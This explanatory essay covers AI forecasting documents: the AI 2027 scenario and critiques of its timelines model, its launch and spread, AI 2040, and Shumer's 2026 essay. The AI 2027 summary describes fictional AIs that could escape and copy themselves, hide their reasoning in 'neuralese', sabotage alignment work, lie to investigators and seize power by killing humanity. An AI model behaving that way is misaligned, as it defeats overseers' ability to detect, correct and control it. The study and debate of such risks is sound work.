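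In July 2026 Aschenbrenner's fund nearly collapsed. 晓静 reports that for each dollar of its own, the fund held about $1.60 of investments it expected to rise and $1 of bets on falling prices, which were meant to protect them. The fund had bet against the memory-chip maker Micron to offset its holdings in Micron's rivals SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. The software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by 30% to 50%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, gives a higher figure for the borrowing, about four to one. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. The fund lost 67% that month. In August Fortune (2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading,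 though such an inquiry does not mean the fund is its target.

The fund managed more than $10 billion at the latest count, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (19 November 2026), which is based on a Financial Times report. Most of that was in private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. Hedgeweek puts the fund's earlier peak at more than $20 billion, while 晓静 puts it at nearly $40 billion at the end of June. The returns in the November letter fit the lower figure better. The fund was up 88.5% for the year by September despite losing 65% in the third quarter, so it must have multiplied its money about 5.4 times in the first half. That would have turned the roughly $4 billion it held at the start of the year into about $22 billion. The higher figure may include new investors' money or assets bought with loans.

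The fund's gains and crash are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The fund made money because investors paid more for memory chips and power equipment, which they could do without believing in superintelligence. It lost money because it had borrowed heavily and its hedges failed.

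## What does AI 2027 describe, and how was its forecast built?

*AI 2027* gives dates and events to much of the sequence that Aschenbrenner had argued for, from automated research to superintelligence and a race with China. The scenario runs from mid-2025 to 2030, with a brief look at 2035, and most of its events happen in 2027.

### From unreliable agents to Agent-4

The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In 2025, AI agents impress people in demonstrations but bungle real tasks. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and focuses on models that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. A cheaper version goes on sale late that year. Share prices rise 30% over 2026, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

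China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, partly because of American export controls on chips. In mid-2026 China's leader starts merging the country's AI research into a collective under the company DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a single site at a nuclear power plant. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself to other servers and avoid detection, so the company keeps it in-house. A month later China steals it. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues work out how the thieves could use an insider's login to copy 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage.

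Agent-3 follows in March, thanks to two advances. The first lets the model reason by passing long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing in English. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". It could carry more than 1,000 times as much information, but people can no longer read what the model is thinking. The second is a training loop in which a model uses a lot of computing power to solve a problem, and its successor learns to reach the same answer with much less. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 lacks the judgement to choose good experiments.

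In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to be honest, and it fabricates data less often, but researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. By September they have Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. It wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and treats its other instructions as annoying constraints. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

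The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

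### One vote, two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. China's AI is misaligned too. Each AI persuades its government to build weapons and robot factories. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries switch to a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The treaty is a bargain between the AIs at humanity's expense. Once robots can run the economy, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts down the survivors.

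In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. It cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies about past work and get contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models that reason in readable English. The first of these speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To preserve OpenBrain's lead, the President merges rival companies' computing power into it, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, which betrays its own government in return for resources in space.

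The second ending is happier, but things go well largely because the ten to twenty executives and officials who control the superintelligence use that power fairly decently. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the decision to slow down, but do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. They also expect misalignment to be much easier to notice if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly faithful English rather than neuralese, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

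### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. Many times, they reached an ending, discarded the draft and started again. They say they arrived at the race ending without aiming for it, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Those who commented on drafts included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's claims. Commenters did not necessarily agree with the result.

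Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the climb from there to superintelligence could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than they describe. Their tabletop exercise, which takes four hours and 8 to 14 players, starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. They chose that moment because it is the last one in the scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After it, governments start to consider extreme measures, and the games end very differently from one another, a few of them in a world war.

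### What the supplements do

Five research supplements accompany the story. The one on computing power estimates how many advanced chips exist, who has them and how many copies of a model OpenBrain could run. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3, for example, are based on the assumption that the company uses 6% of its computing power to run them. The security supplement gives the basis for the theft in the story. It rates OpenBrain's defenses on a scale from the think tank RAND. The company starts at a level that stops only low-priority attacks, and later can withstand top criminal gangs but not a determined state.

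The supplement on AI goals surveys what an advanced AI might want. Researchers have no consensus on this, so the authors picked one possibility to make the story concrete. Agent-4 does not care about human preferences at all, though the authors think it quite plausible that such an AI would care at least somewhat. If it did, the race ending might change a good deal.

Of the other two supplements, the timelines forecast estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The authors imported the computing estimates directly into the story. They used the timelines model mostly to check that 2027 was plausible, and would have rewritten the story if its results had convinced them otherwise.

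### Two routes to the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define the milestone in *Timelines Forecast* as the point when the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extends the trend in AI time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the horizon on its mostly software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic use a doubling time of 4.5 months, starting from the best public model of early 2025, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. They then estimate how long the horizon must be before an AI counts as a superhuman coder.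 Jurkovic estimates about six weeks of work, while Lifland estimates ten years, partly because he thinks METR's tasks are easier than real ones.

Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold of six weeks takes about ten doublings, and going to Lifland's threshold of ten years takes just over 16. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, counting from March 2025, Jurkovic's threshold falls in December 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. But both forecasters put a probability of 40% or more on faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, which would move the dates to August 2027 and spring 2028. The full model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortens the wait further because improving AIs speed up the research. A computer repeats the calculation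 thousands of times with values drawn from wide ranges.

The second method, which Lifland trusts more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on those tasks, then adds the gaps between doing those tasks and doing the real job. The table gives median estimates of each gap's size, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, from the two authors and from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that made independent estimates.

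| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interlocking projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they have missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
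| Rough total | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The totals are approximate, because the medians of lopsided ranges don't add up exactly. They are also longer than the calendar time the model predicts, because AI help speeds up the later work. The largest disagreement is over work without clear feedback. An AI can check its score at any time on RE-Bench, but it can't get one from a manager with a half-formed idea.

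### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it, then divides by how much AI speeds them up. At a 25-fold speed-up, a step that would take people ten years takes about five months. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the multiplier is 4 for the superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best humans at all AI research, 250 for one vastly better than those humans, and 2,000 for superintelligence. In the race ending, these milestones arrive in March, August, November and December 2027, respectively.

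The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which does not accelerate. The median forecast for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, with wide uncertainty, so the story's nine months is slightly faster than the median. AI 2027 adds that progress would probably be slower if the coder came later, because a hard first step suggests that the next ones are hard too.

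### Why the title names the most likely year

Lifland's published results show how far apart a modal year and a median can be.

| Lifland's forecast of the superhuman coder | Modal year | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time-horizon method, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Gaps method, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
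| Gaps method, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The ranges are skewed towards later dates because the coder cannot arrive in the past, but an unexpected obstacle could delay it for decades. Those late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely date. Allowing for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy, Lifland put the median at 2030, Jurkovic at 2028 and FutureSearch at 2033. Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028, partly because of this modelling.

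### The curve that reaches infinity

The faster-than-exponential curve has drawn the most serious technical criticism. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take less than 45 months, however many there are. The time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of its starting value or the length of task the superhuman coder needs. This is why thresholds of six weeks and ten years gave arrival dates only about eight months apart. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median slipped to 2035.

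In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, fitted two curves to METR's data. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Eleven data points are too few to choose between them, so the early dates depend heavily on a 10% figure that AI 2027's forecasters picked by judgement and at first treated as certain.

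Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea behind it, arguing that moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to ten-day tasks. By then Lifland had revised both methods, crediting Peter Johnson, another critic, with suggesting or inspiring every change. The new version made accelerating growth more likely at long horizons than at short ones. It also took better account of diminishing returns to research, which on its own added 13 months to one median and eight to the other. Together, the changes made the medians 18 and 15 months later. The modeled probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%, but it rested partly on the disputed curve, and Lifland put it above 10% without that curve.

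### A misleading graph and a bug

Many readers saw a graph that plotted METR's data with a steep curve running to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The forecasting model did not produce this curve. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph online, and Kokotajlo noted that a newly released AI model fitted the curve. After titotal questioned the graph, Lifland plotted actual simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and accepted that the graph did not resemble a typical one. The new AI model's fit to the curve was therefore poor evidence for the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised and paid titotal $500 under the project's reward scheme for finding errors.

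The forecasters admitted a coding error in December 2025. Their program was meant to gradually increase how much AI speeds up research, from its 2025 level to its level when the superhuman coder arrives. In their example, research should be 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error moved the median forecast about nine months earlier. By running the formula backwards, titotal had already found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped it up by 3% to 30%. The coding error is consistent with that discrepancy.

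*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes titotal's critique but argues that in several places it demands too close a match with past data. Lifland argued that there is little data on the important factors, and that a published guess is better than a hidden one because others can criticise it. That is a good reason to publish the model, but a weaker reason to treat its output as evidence separate from its authors' opinions. Since December 2025 the forecast has carried a notice that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The AI Futures Project has since replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the original forecast did.

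### Missing gaps and slow steps

The second method avoids some of these problems, but *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objects that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones. One reply agrees that this is a danger, recalling that people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but says that earlier tests were more obviously far from real work. Jurkovic's forecast adds three months for unknown gaps, and FutureSearch's adds nearly 15. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains FutureSearch's later dates, points to work that a list of skills can easily miss, such as deciding which approach to try first and how to divide a project among many agents.

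Steve Newman, who had read a draft, disputed the 250-fold speed-up using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody can accelerate limit how much faster the whole can run. If 1% of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can't run more than 100 times faster. A 250-fold gain requires the unaccelerated part to be below 0.4%, which is hard to achieve in research that includes waiting for training runs.

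Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also read the draft, answered with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. Vast numbers of copies of the best mathematicians, thinking a thousand times faster, would surely speed up the subject enormously because they could do every step themselves. On this view, a long list of tasks is no obstacle, and the limit is computing power for experiments. The takeoff model includes that limit, which is why 50,000 superhuman coders at 30 times human speed bring only a fourfold gain. For gains above about 25-fold, Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on AIs being much better than people at choosing which experiments to run. Nobody in 2025 could measure how far better choices make up for scarce chips, and the story's timeline from August to December 2027 depends on this.

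## How were these documents launched, and which design choices helped them spread?

Most people who heard about *AI 2027* in the spring of 2025 probably did so through a podcast, a newspaper column or somebody else's video, and few are likely to have opened its timelines forecast. The AI Futures Project had arranged some of that coverage before publication, and the rest resulted from its choices about the scenario's form.

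### The launches

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 alongside an investment firm of the same name, so news about either one publicized the other. Investors and officials, whom its argument concerned most, shared the essay, while Ivanka Trump's praise reached people who do not follow AI. Ten months after its release, a New York Times columnist described it as widely read in policy circles, in an article The Star republished as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

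*AI 2027* took most of a year to produce. The team started in the summer of 2024, and Scott Alexander, who already had a large readership, volunteered part-time on the writing and publicity from October. The AI Futures Project thanks about 80 people by name for reviewing the text, including the philosopher William MacAskill and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Steve Newman read a draft and then published his objection about Amdahl's law, which also publicized the scenario. The team had run its tabletop exercise with researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists, so some likely readers may have acted out a version of the plot.

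Austin Chen of Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects, saw a preview of an early draft and was "a bit unimpressed", according to a comment Chen left under the funding request from the AI Futures Project (2025). Chen thought too many people had worked on the prose and the site design, but that the team had a polished product by launch. This is one person's recollection, and Chen approved the request in the same comment. The weaknesses Chen remembered were in the presentation, which Alexander and the web designers were there to fix.

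In the last week of March 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland showed the New York Times columnist around their small office in Berkeley, where Kokotajlo wrote the scenario's milestones on a whiteboard. The site went live on 3 April, the same day the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview of just over three hours with Kokotajlo and Alexander. According to the podcast's listing, they went through the scenario and also discussed Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI and Alexander's advice on blogging. Alexander, who rarely goes on podcasts, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he hoped his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to talk about a famine. He later reminded his readers that he did not work for the project and had only rewritten some of its drafts, as quoted in Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project*.

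Interviews followed for six weeks. On 15 April the two forecasters explained the scenario to an audience interested in law and national security in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo also appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, and with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. On 15 May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published another long conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025, available in a university copy). Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the policy writer Dean Ball praised the scenario early on, though Ball's views differ a good deal from the team's.

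Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. Even if all those viewers had then visited the site, they would make up only about a sixth of its visitors. The count excludes audio listeners, but the interview is unlikely to have been the main way people found the site.

### What each choice could do

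Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, designed and built the *AI 2027* site. A panel beside the text shows figures about the fictional world, which change as the reader scrolls from one month to the next. After the committee's vote, the reader chooses which ending to follow. Links at the top lead to a PDF, an audio version and a video.

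Some people shared the site for its looks. *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), a blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, links to it with the single comment that the design is amazing. The link appears between two New York Times articles, one forecasting total AI domination by 2027 and the other arguing that AGI is unlikely any time soon. A San Francisco bar also held an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour" where it played a meme of an anime girl dancing in front of the panel, a joke that relies on people recognising the panel.

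In a post asking for donations, Lightcone Infrastructure guesses that it deserves about 30% of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027*, and says that many teams have since asked for similar sites. Lightcone also worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence, and puts its share of the credit there at roughly 7%. The book became a bestseller but, by Lightcone's account, did not become as prominent as *AI 2027*.

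The title "AI 2027" also made the forecast easy to pass on, because people who never opened the site could repeat or dispute its two-word claim. The team does not seem to have chosen it for that reason. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the story's date, partly, Alexander wrote, because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The short title leaves out that qualification, so the forecast is also easy to misunderstand.

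Kokotajlo's history gave journalists a reason to listen to him. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, risking millions of dollars in shares. The New York Times column, the Lawfare podcast and the notes to Patel's interview all introduce him as a former OpenAI employee. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who expected slower progress than the scenario describes, gave the project a token donation and said Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower was one reason it might get attention from the public and policymakers. Insider credibility also helped Aschenbrenner, but Citrini's memo spread without it.

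Free access removed an obstacle, since a paywall would have stopped many casual visitors. But it cannot explain why this scenario took off, because nearly every AI scenario is free, including those that hardly anyone has read. Publishing it as a web page also helped, since a bare PDF is unpleasant to read on a phone. Lightcone makes the same point about another report it put online, which it thinks would otherwise probably have been an embedded PDF.

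More unusually, the AI Futures Project invited disagreement. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet. Diego Basch took an even $100 bet that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 to win $100 that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate by April 2028 than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Most of the other proposed bets depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the team looked for bets on other questions.

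These sums are too small to have drawn a crowd alone, but they made replying normal. Unlike a vague forecast, the scenario also gave critics a named person to address and specific claims to correct, such as the prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The YouTube channel AI Explained disputed that public reaction to hacking AIs would be so muted, Lifland argued a separate point in the comments, and the team linked to the exchange from its blog. Each round gave a participant's audience a new reason to look at the scenario.

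### Other people's videos

The scenario reached its largest audience through adaptations by outsiders. It already resembled a script, with a month-by-month plot, characters and two endings. One early YouTube host recapped the text page by page, withheld any opinion to hear what viewers thought, and got 575 comments. A BBC World Service video about the scenario did unusually well for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna did 8.1 times as well as that channel's average.

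The biggest video about *AI 2027* came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling pressing global problems. Its new YouTube channel, AI in Context, released *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), presented by Aric Floyd, on 9 July 2025. The announcement, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (80,000 Hours, 2025), went to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers and urged the broader public to join the conversation. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by late December, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025). In March 2026, *New Video* (ChanaMessinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that the July video had passed 10 million early that year. The *AI 2027* site's "Watch" link now leads to it.

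The film took about nine weeks and 450 staff hours to make, and cost roughly $160,000 including staff time. Viewers watched 29% of it on average, or about ten minutes, for a total of 1.4 million hours at 11 cents an hour. So most of the 8.9 million views were of only part of a summary, by people who may never have opened the scenario. The team has no good data on who the viewers were or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

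ChanaMessinger's retrospective lists more than a dozen possible reasons for the success, including the cinematic lighting and the repeated testing of titles and thumbnails, which it describes as crucial. ChanaMessinger also suspects that the topic does well by default, and the team's next video offers a rough check. It covered the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and it had the same presenter, a similar budget and about the same amount of work. Its viewers stayed longer and clicked more often, yet it had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the first video. Some of that gap is because the first video had been out for three months longer and benefited from the novelty of a new channel. But *AI 2027* was still getting more daily views than the newer video on most days after the second launch. Viewers also seem to have shared it more, since traffic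 from outside YouTube made up 4% of its views, against 1.1% for the newer video. The subject probably explains a good part of the first video's success.

### *AI 2040*, a second attempt by the same team

On 9 July 2026, a year to the day after that video, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* worked on it, joined by Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Lightcone Infrastructure had also been working on the sequel, according to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. If good production and a credible team were enough to make a scenario spread, this one should have spread too.

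Its story starts much like the earlier one, except that the American government acts with unusual foresight. In 2029 the US proposes joint regulation of AI to China, which agrees because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race anyway. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. The two governments take control of new production, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side inspects. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the authors do not propose waiting for ever. Another is that arms control agreements tend to collapse, and this one would do so before a long delay was over.

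In *AI 2040*, AI companies keep training models through the early 2030s, but they publish their research and stay below a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the middle of the decade, everyone pauses once AIs are about as able as the best human experts. Those AIs work on alignment and much else inside heavily secured data centres. The economy grows so fast that a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. *AI 2040* estimates that without the deal, superintelligence would have come in 2030. It compares this plan with four others, which range from racing ahead to shutting down frontier AI. Many readers find the politics hard to believe on both the American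 and Chinese sides.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 3 April 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| Main aim | Prediction | Recommendation |
| The year in the name | Most likely year for AGI when published | Arrival of superintelligence after a delay |
| Scott Alexander's part | Listed author, rewrote the text | Smaller, not listed |
| Formats | Website, PDF, audio, later a video | Website, PDF, audio |
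| Invitation to reply | Cash for errors and rival scenarios, bets | Request for rival plans |
| Early figures | Almost a million visitors in the first weeks | 60 likes and 12 comments on a follow-up post the next day |

The modest newsletter figures in the last row are no guide to how many people opened the scenario. Many visitors to the website may never see the newsletter, and the follow-up post was a list of research ideas for specialists. Other signs of the scenario's reach are mixed. Axios covered the release, and Kokotajlo explained the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) and on a Lawfare podcast. A fan also turned the text into an unofficial visual novel.

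If *AI 2040* had a much smaller audience, that would be evidence that a scrolling website, a respected team and a year in the title are not enough to make a scenario go viral, since it had all three. It would not show which difference mattered, because so many things changed at once. *AI 2040* had less of Alexander's prose, and the team left his name off it, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. It came out in a year already crowded with AI essays, and it had lost the advantage of surprise. The comparison is also early, because the video that brought *AI 2027* most of its viewers came out three months after the scenario, and a video could still do the same for *AI 2040*.

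The switch from prediction to recommendation is still the most plausible single cause. A forecast that AI might kill nearly everyone by 2030 concerns every reader personally, and people can argue about it after hearing one sentence, whereas they need to know what is in a plan for inspecting data centres before they can argue about it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the newsletter writer thezvi took the plan seriously but expected most people who discuss it not to read it, and to reduce it to a few lines about slowing down and making a deal with China. Axios had already shortened it to slowing everything down. In a discussion thread on *AI 2040*, one member of the Effective Altruism Forum said they had always struggled to see who such documents were for.

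The year in the title of *AI 2027* is when the trouble starts, whereas 2040 is the date of a successful postponement and so isn't alarming. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of both scenarios, recommended removing the dates from the 2040 scenario because readers would fixate on that year and miss the details. Thezvi replied that such a story needs dates, and that critics would rightly have mocked one without them. Both can be right, because a year may help a scenario get noticed and also be all that most people remember of it.

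The request for replies had also changed. *AI 2027* offered $100 to anyone who reported a mistake. The day after *Plan A* launched, its lead author asked for rival scenarios about an indefinite halt, treaties that limit chip stocks, or a single international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN (Larsen, 2026). Writing one takes months of specialist work.

### Well-made scenarios that stayed small

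When the AI Futures Project announced its $2,500 prize, it named three earlier scenarios that would have been good enough to win, including Clymer's takeover story. All three were free to read, but none had drawn a response close to that of *AI 2027*. They also lacked its months of preparation, its designers and its launch-day coverage, so they are consistent with almost any explanation that emphasizes the launch.

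The Centre for Future Generations is a closer comparison, because it worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, almost exactly when Kokotajlo's team was writing. It began with 25 factors that could shape AI's future and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether America's lead over China is less than a year. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and grouped the rest into five scenarios. *The future of AI* presents these scenarios, which range from a new AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest) to an intelligence explosion.

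This method is more systematic than writing one period after another and starting again, and it suits officials who want to test a policy against several futures. It works poorly for a general online audience, because five scenarios offer no single date to dispute or ending to dread, and a video-maker would have to choose among them. The Centre was not trying to reach that audience. After *AI 2027* succeeded in the United States, Astral Codex Ten's grant programme gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan of the Centre, whose team explains its scenarios to EU policymakers in person.

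## How did two essays of February 2026 reach millions and unsettle share prices?

Two essays published 12 days apart in February 2026 spread without the long preparation behind *AI 2027*. Matt Shumer, a start-up founder, warned that AI was about to take over most office work. Citrini Research and Alap Shah then imagined what would happen to the economy if it did, and shares of several companies they named fell sharply on the next trading day.

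### A warning to friends and family

Shumer begins *Something Big Is Happening* in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later the whole world had changed. Shumer thinks AI is now where Covid was that February and will matter much more. He wrote the essay for the people in his life who don't work in technology. He had been giving them a polite account of AI, because the honest one made him sound as if he had lost his mind.

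He starts with his own job, where he describes an app in plain English, walks away for four hours and comes back to a finished product, better than he would have made himself. He argues that other office workers will soon have the same experience and that retraining will not save them. Factory workers could move into offices when factories automated, but AI is improving at all mental work at once, including whatever office workers might retrain for. He cites Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and adds that many people in the industry think it is too cautious.

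Shumer spends much of the essay advising readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI model, use it on real work for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt. He ends by asking them to share the essay with someone who should be thinking about AI. People in technology could therefore send it to relatives who had never followed AI, which may help explain its spread.

The essay drew more than 20 million views within 24 hours. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views and 53,000 likes, about one like for every 620 views. The newsletter AI with Alec's *AIWA "The One Thing" #06* gives 73 million views after 48 hours, nearly nine-tenths of the 82 million it gives for a later date. These counts don't separate out traffic from X's own recommendations. In om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, the technology writer Om Malik was sure that very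 few people had read the whole essay. Malik had started and stopped a dozen times.

Fortune's shortened version of *Something Big Is Happening*, published on 11 February, left out some of the evidence that did not depend on Shumer's own experience. A reader's summary of the essay lists METR's finding that AI time horizons double every four to seven months and the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", neither of which is in Fortune's text. Fortune also dropped a passage, quoted in the blog post *AI and taste* (2026), in which Shumer credits GPT-5.3 Codex with something like judgment. He had already made that claim in a product review, *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review*.

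### Could readers trust Shumer's account?

The lawyer Pedro Pavón objected in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the evidence was almost entirely personal. This is a serious weakness, because programming is unusually easy to automate. In Shumer's example the AI tests an app by opening it and clicking the buttons, then fixes whatever fails, but a lawyer negotiating a contract has no such test to run. Shumer's main example from another profession is a single managing partner at a law firm, who still has his job but uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long.

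Pavón also rejected the comparison with Covid, because the virus spread whatever institutions did, while AI has to get through company purchasing, regulation and liability law. Shumer partly concedes this, telling readers that licensed professions and heavily regulated industries will change more slowly, though he thinks these barriers only delay the change.

Other critics pointed to his commercial interest. Shumer's company makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite, and Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, mocked him for warning people about AI and then telling them to buy it. Shumer recommends ChatGPT and Claude, not his company's products, but he also suggests following him on X for news of the best models. Daily Wire host Matt Walsh, however, called the essay "a really good article".

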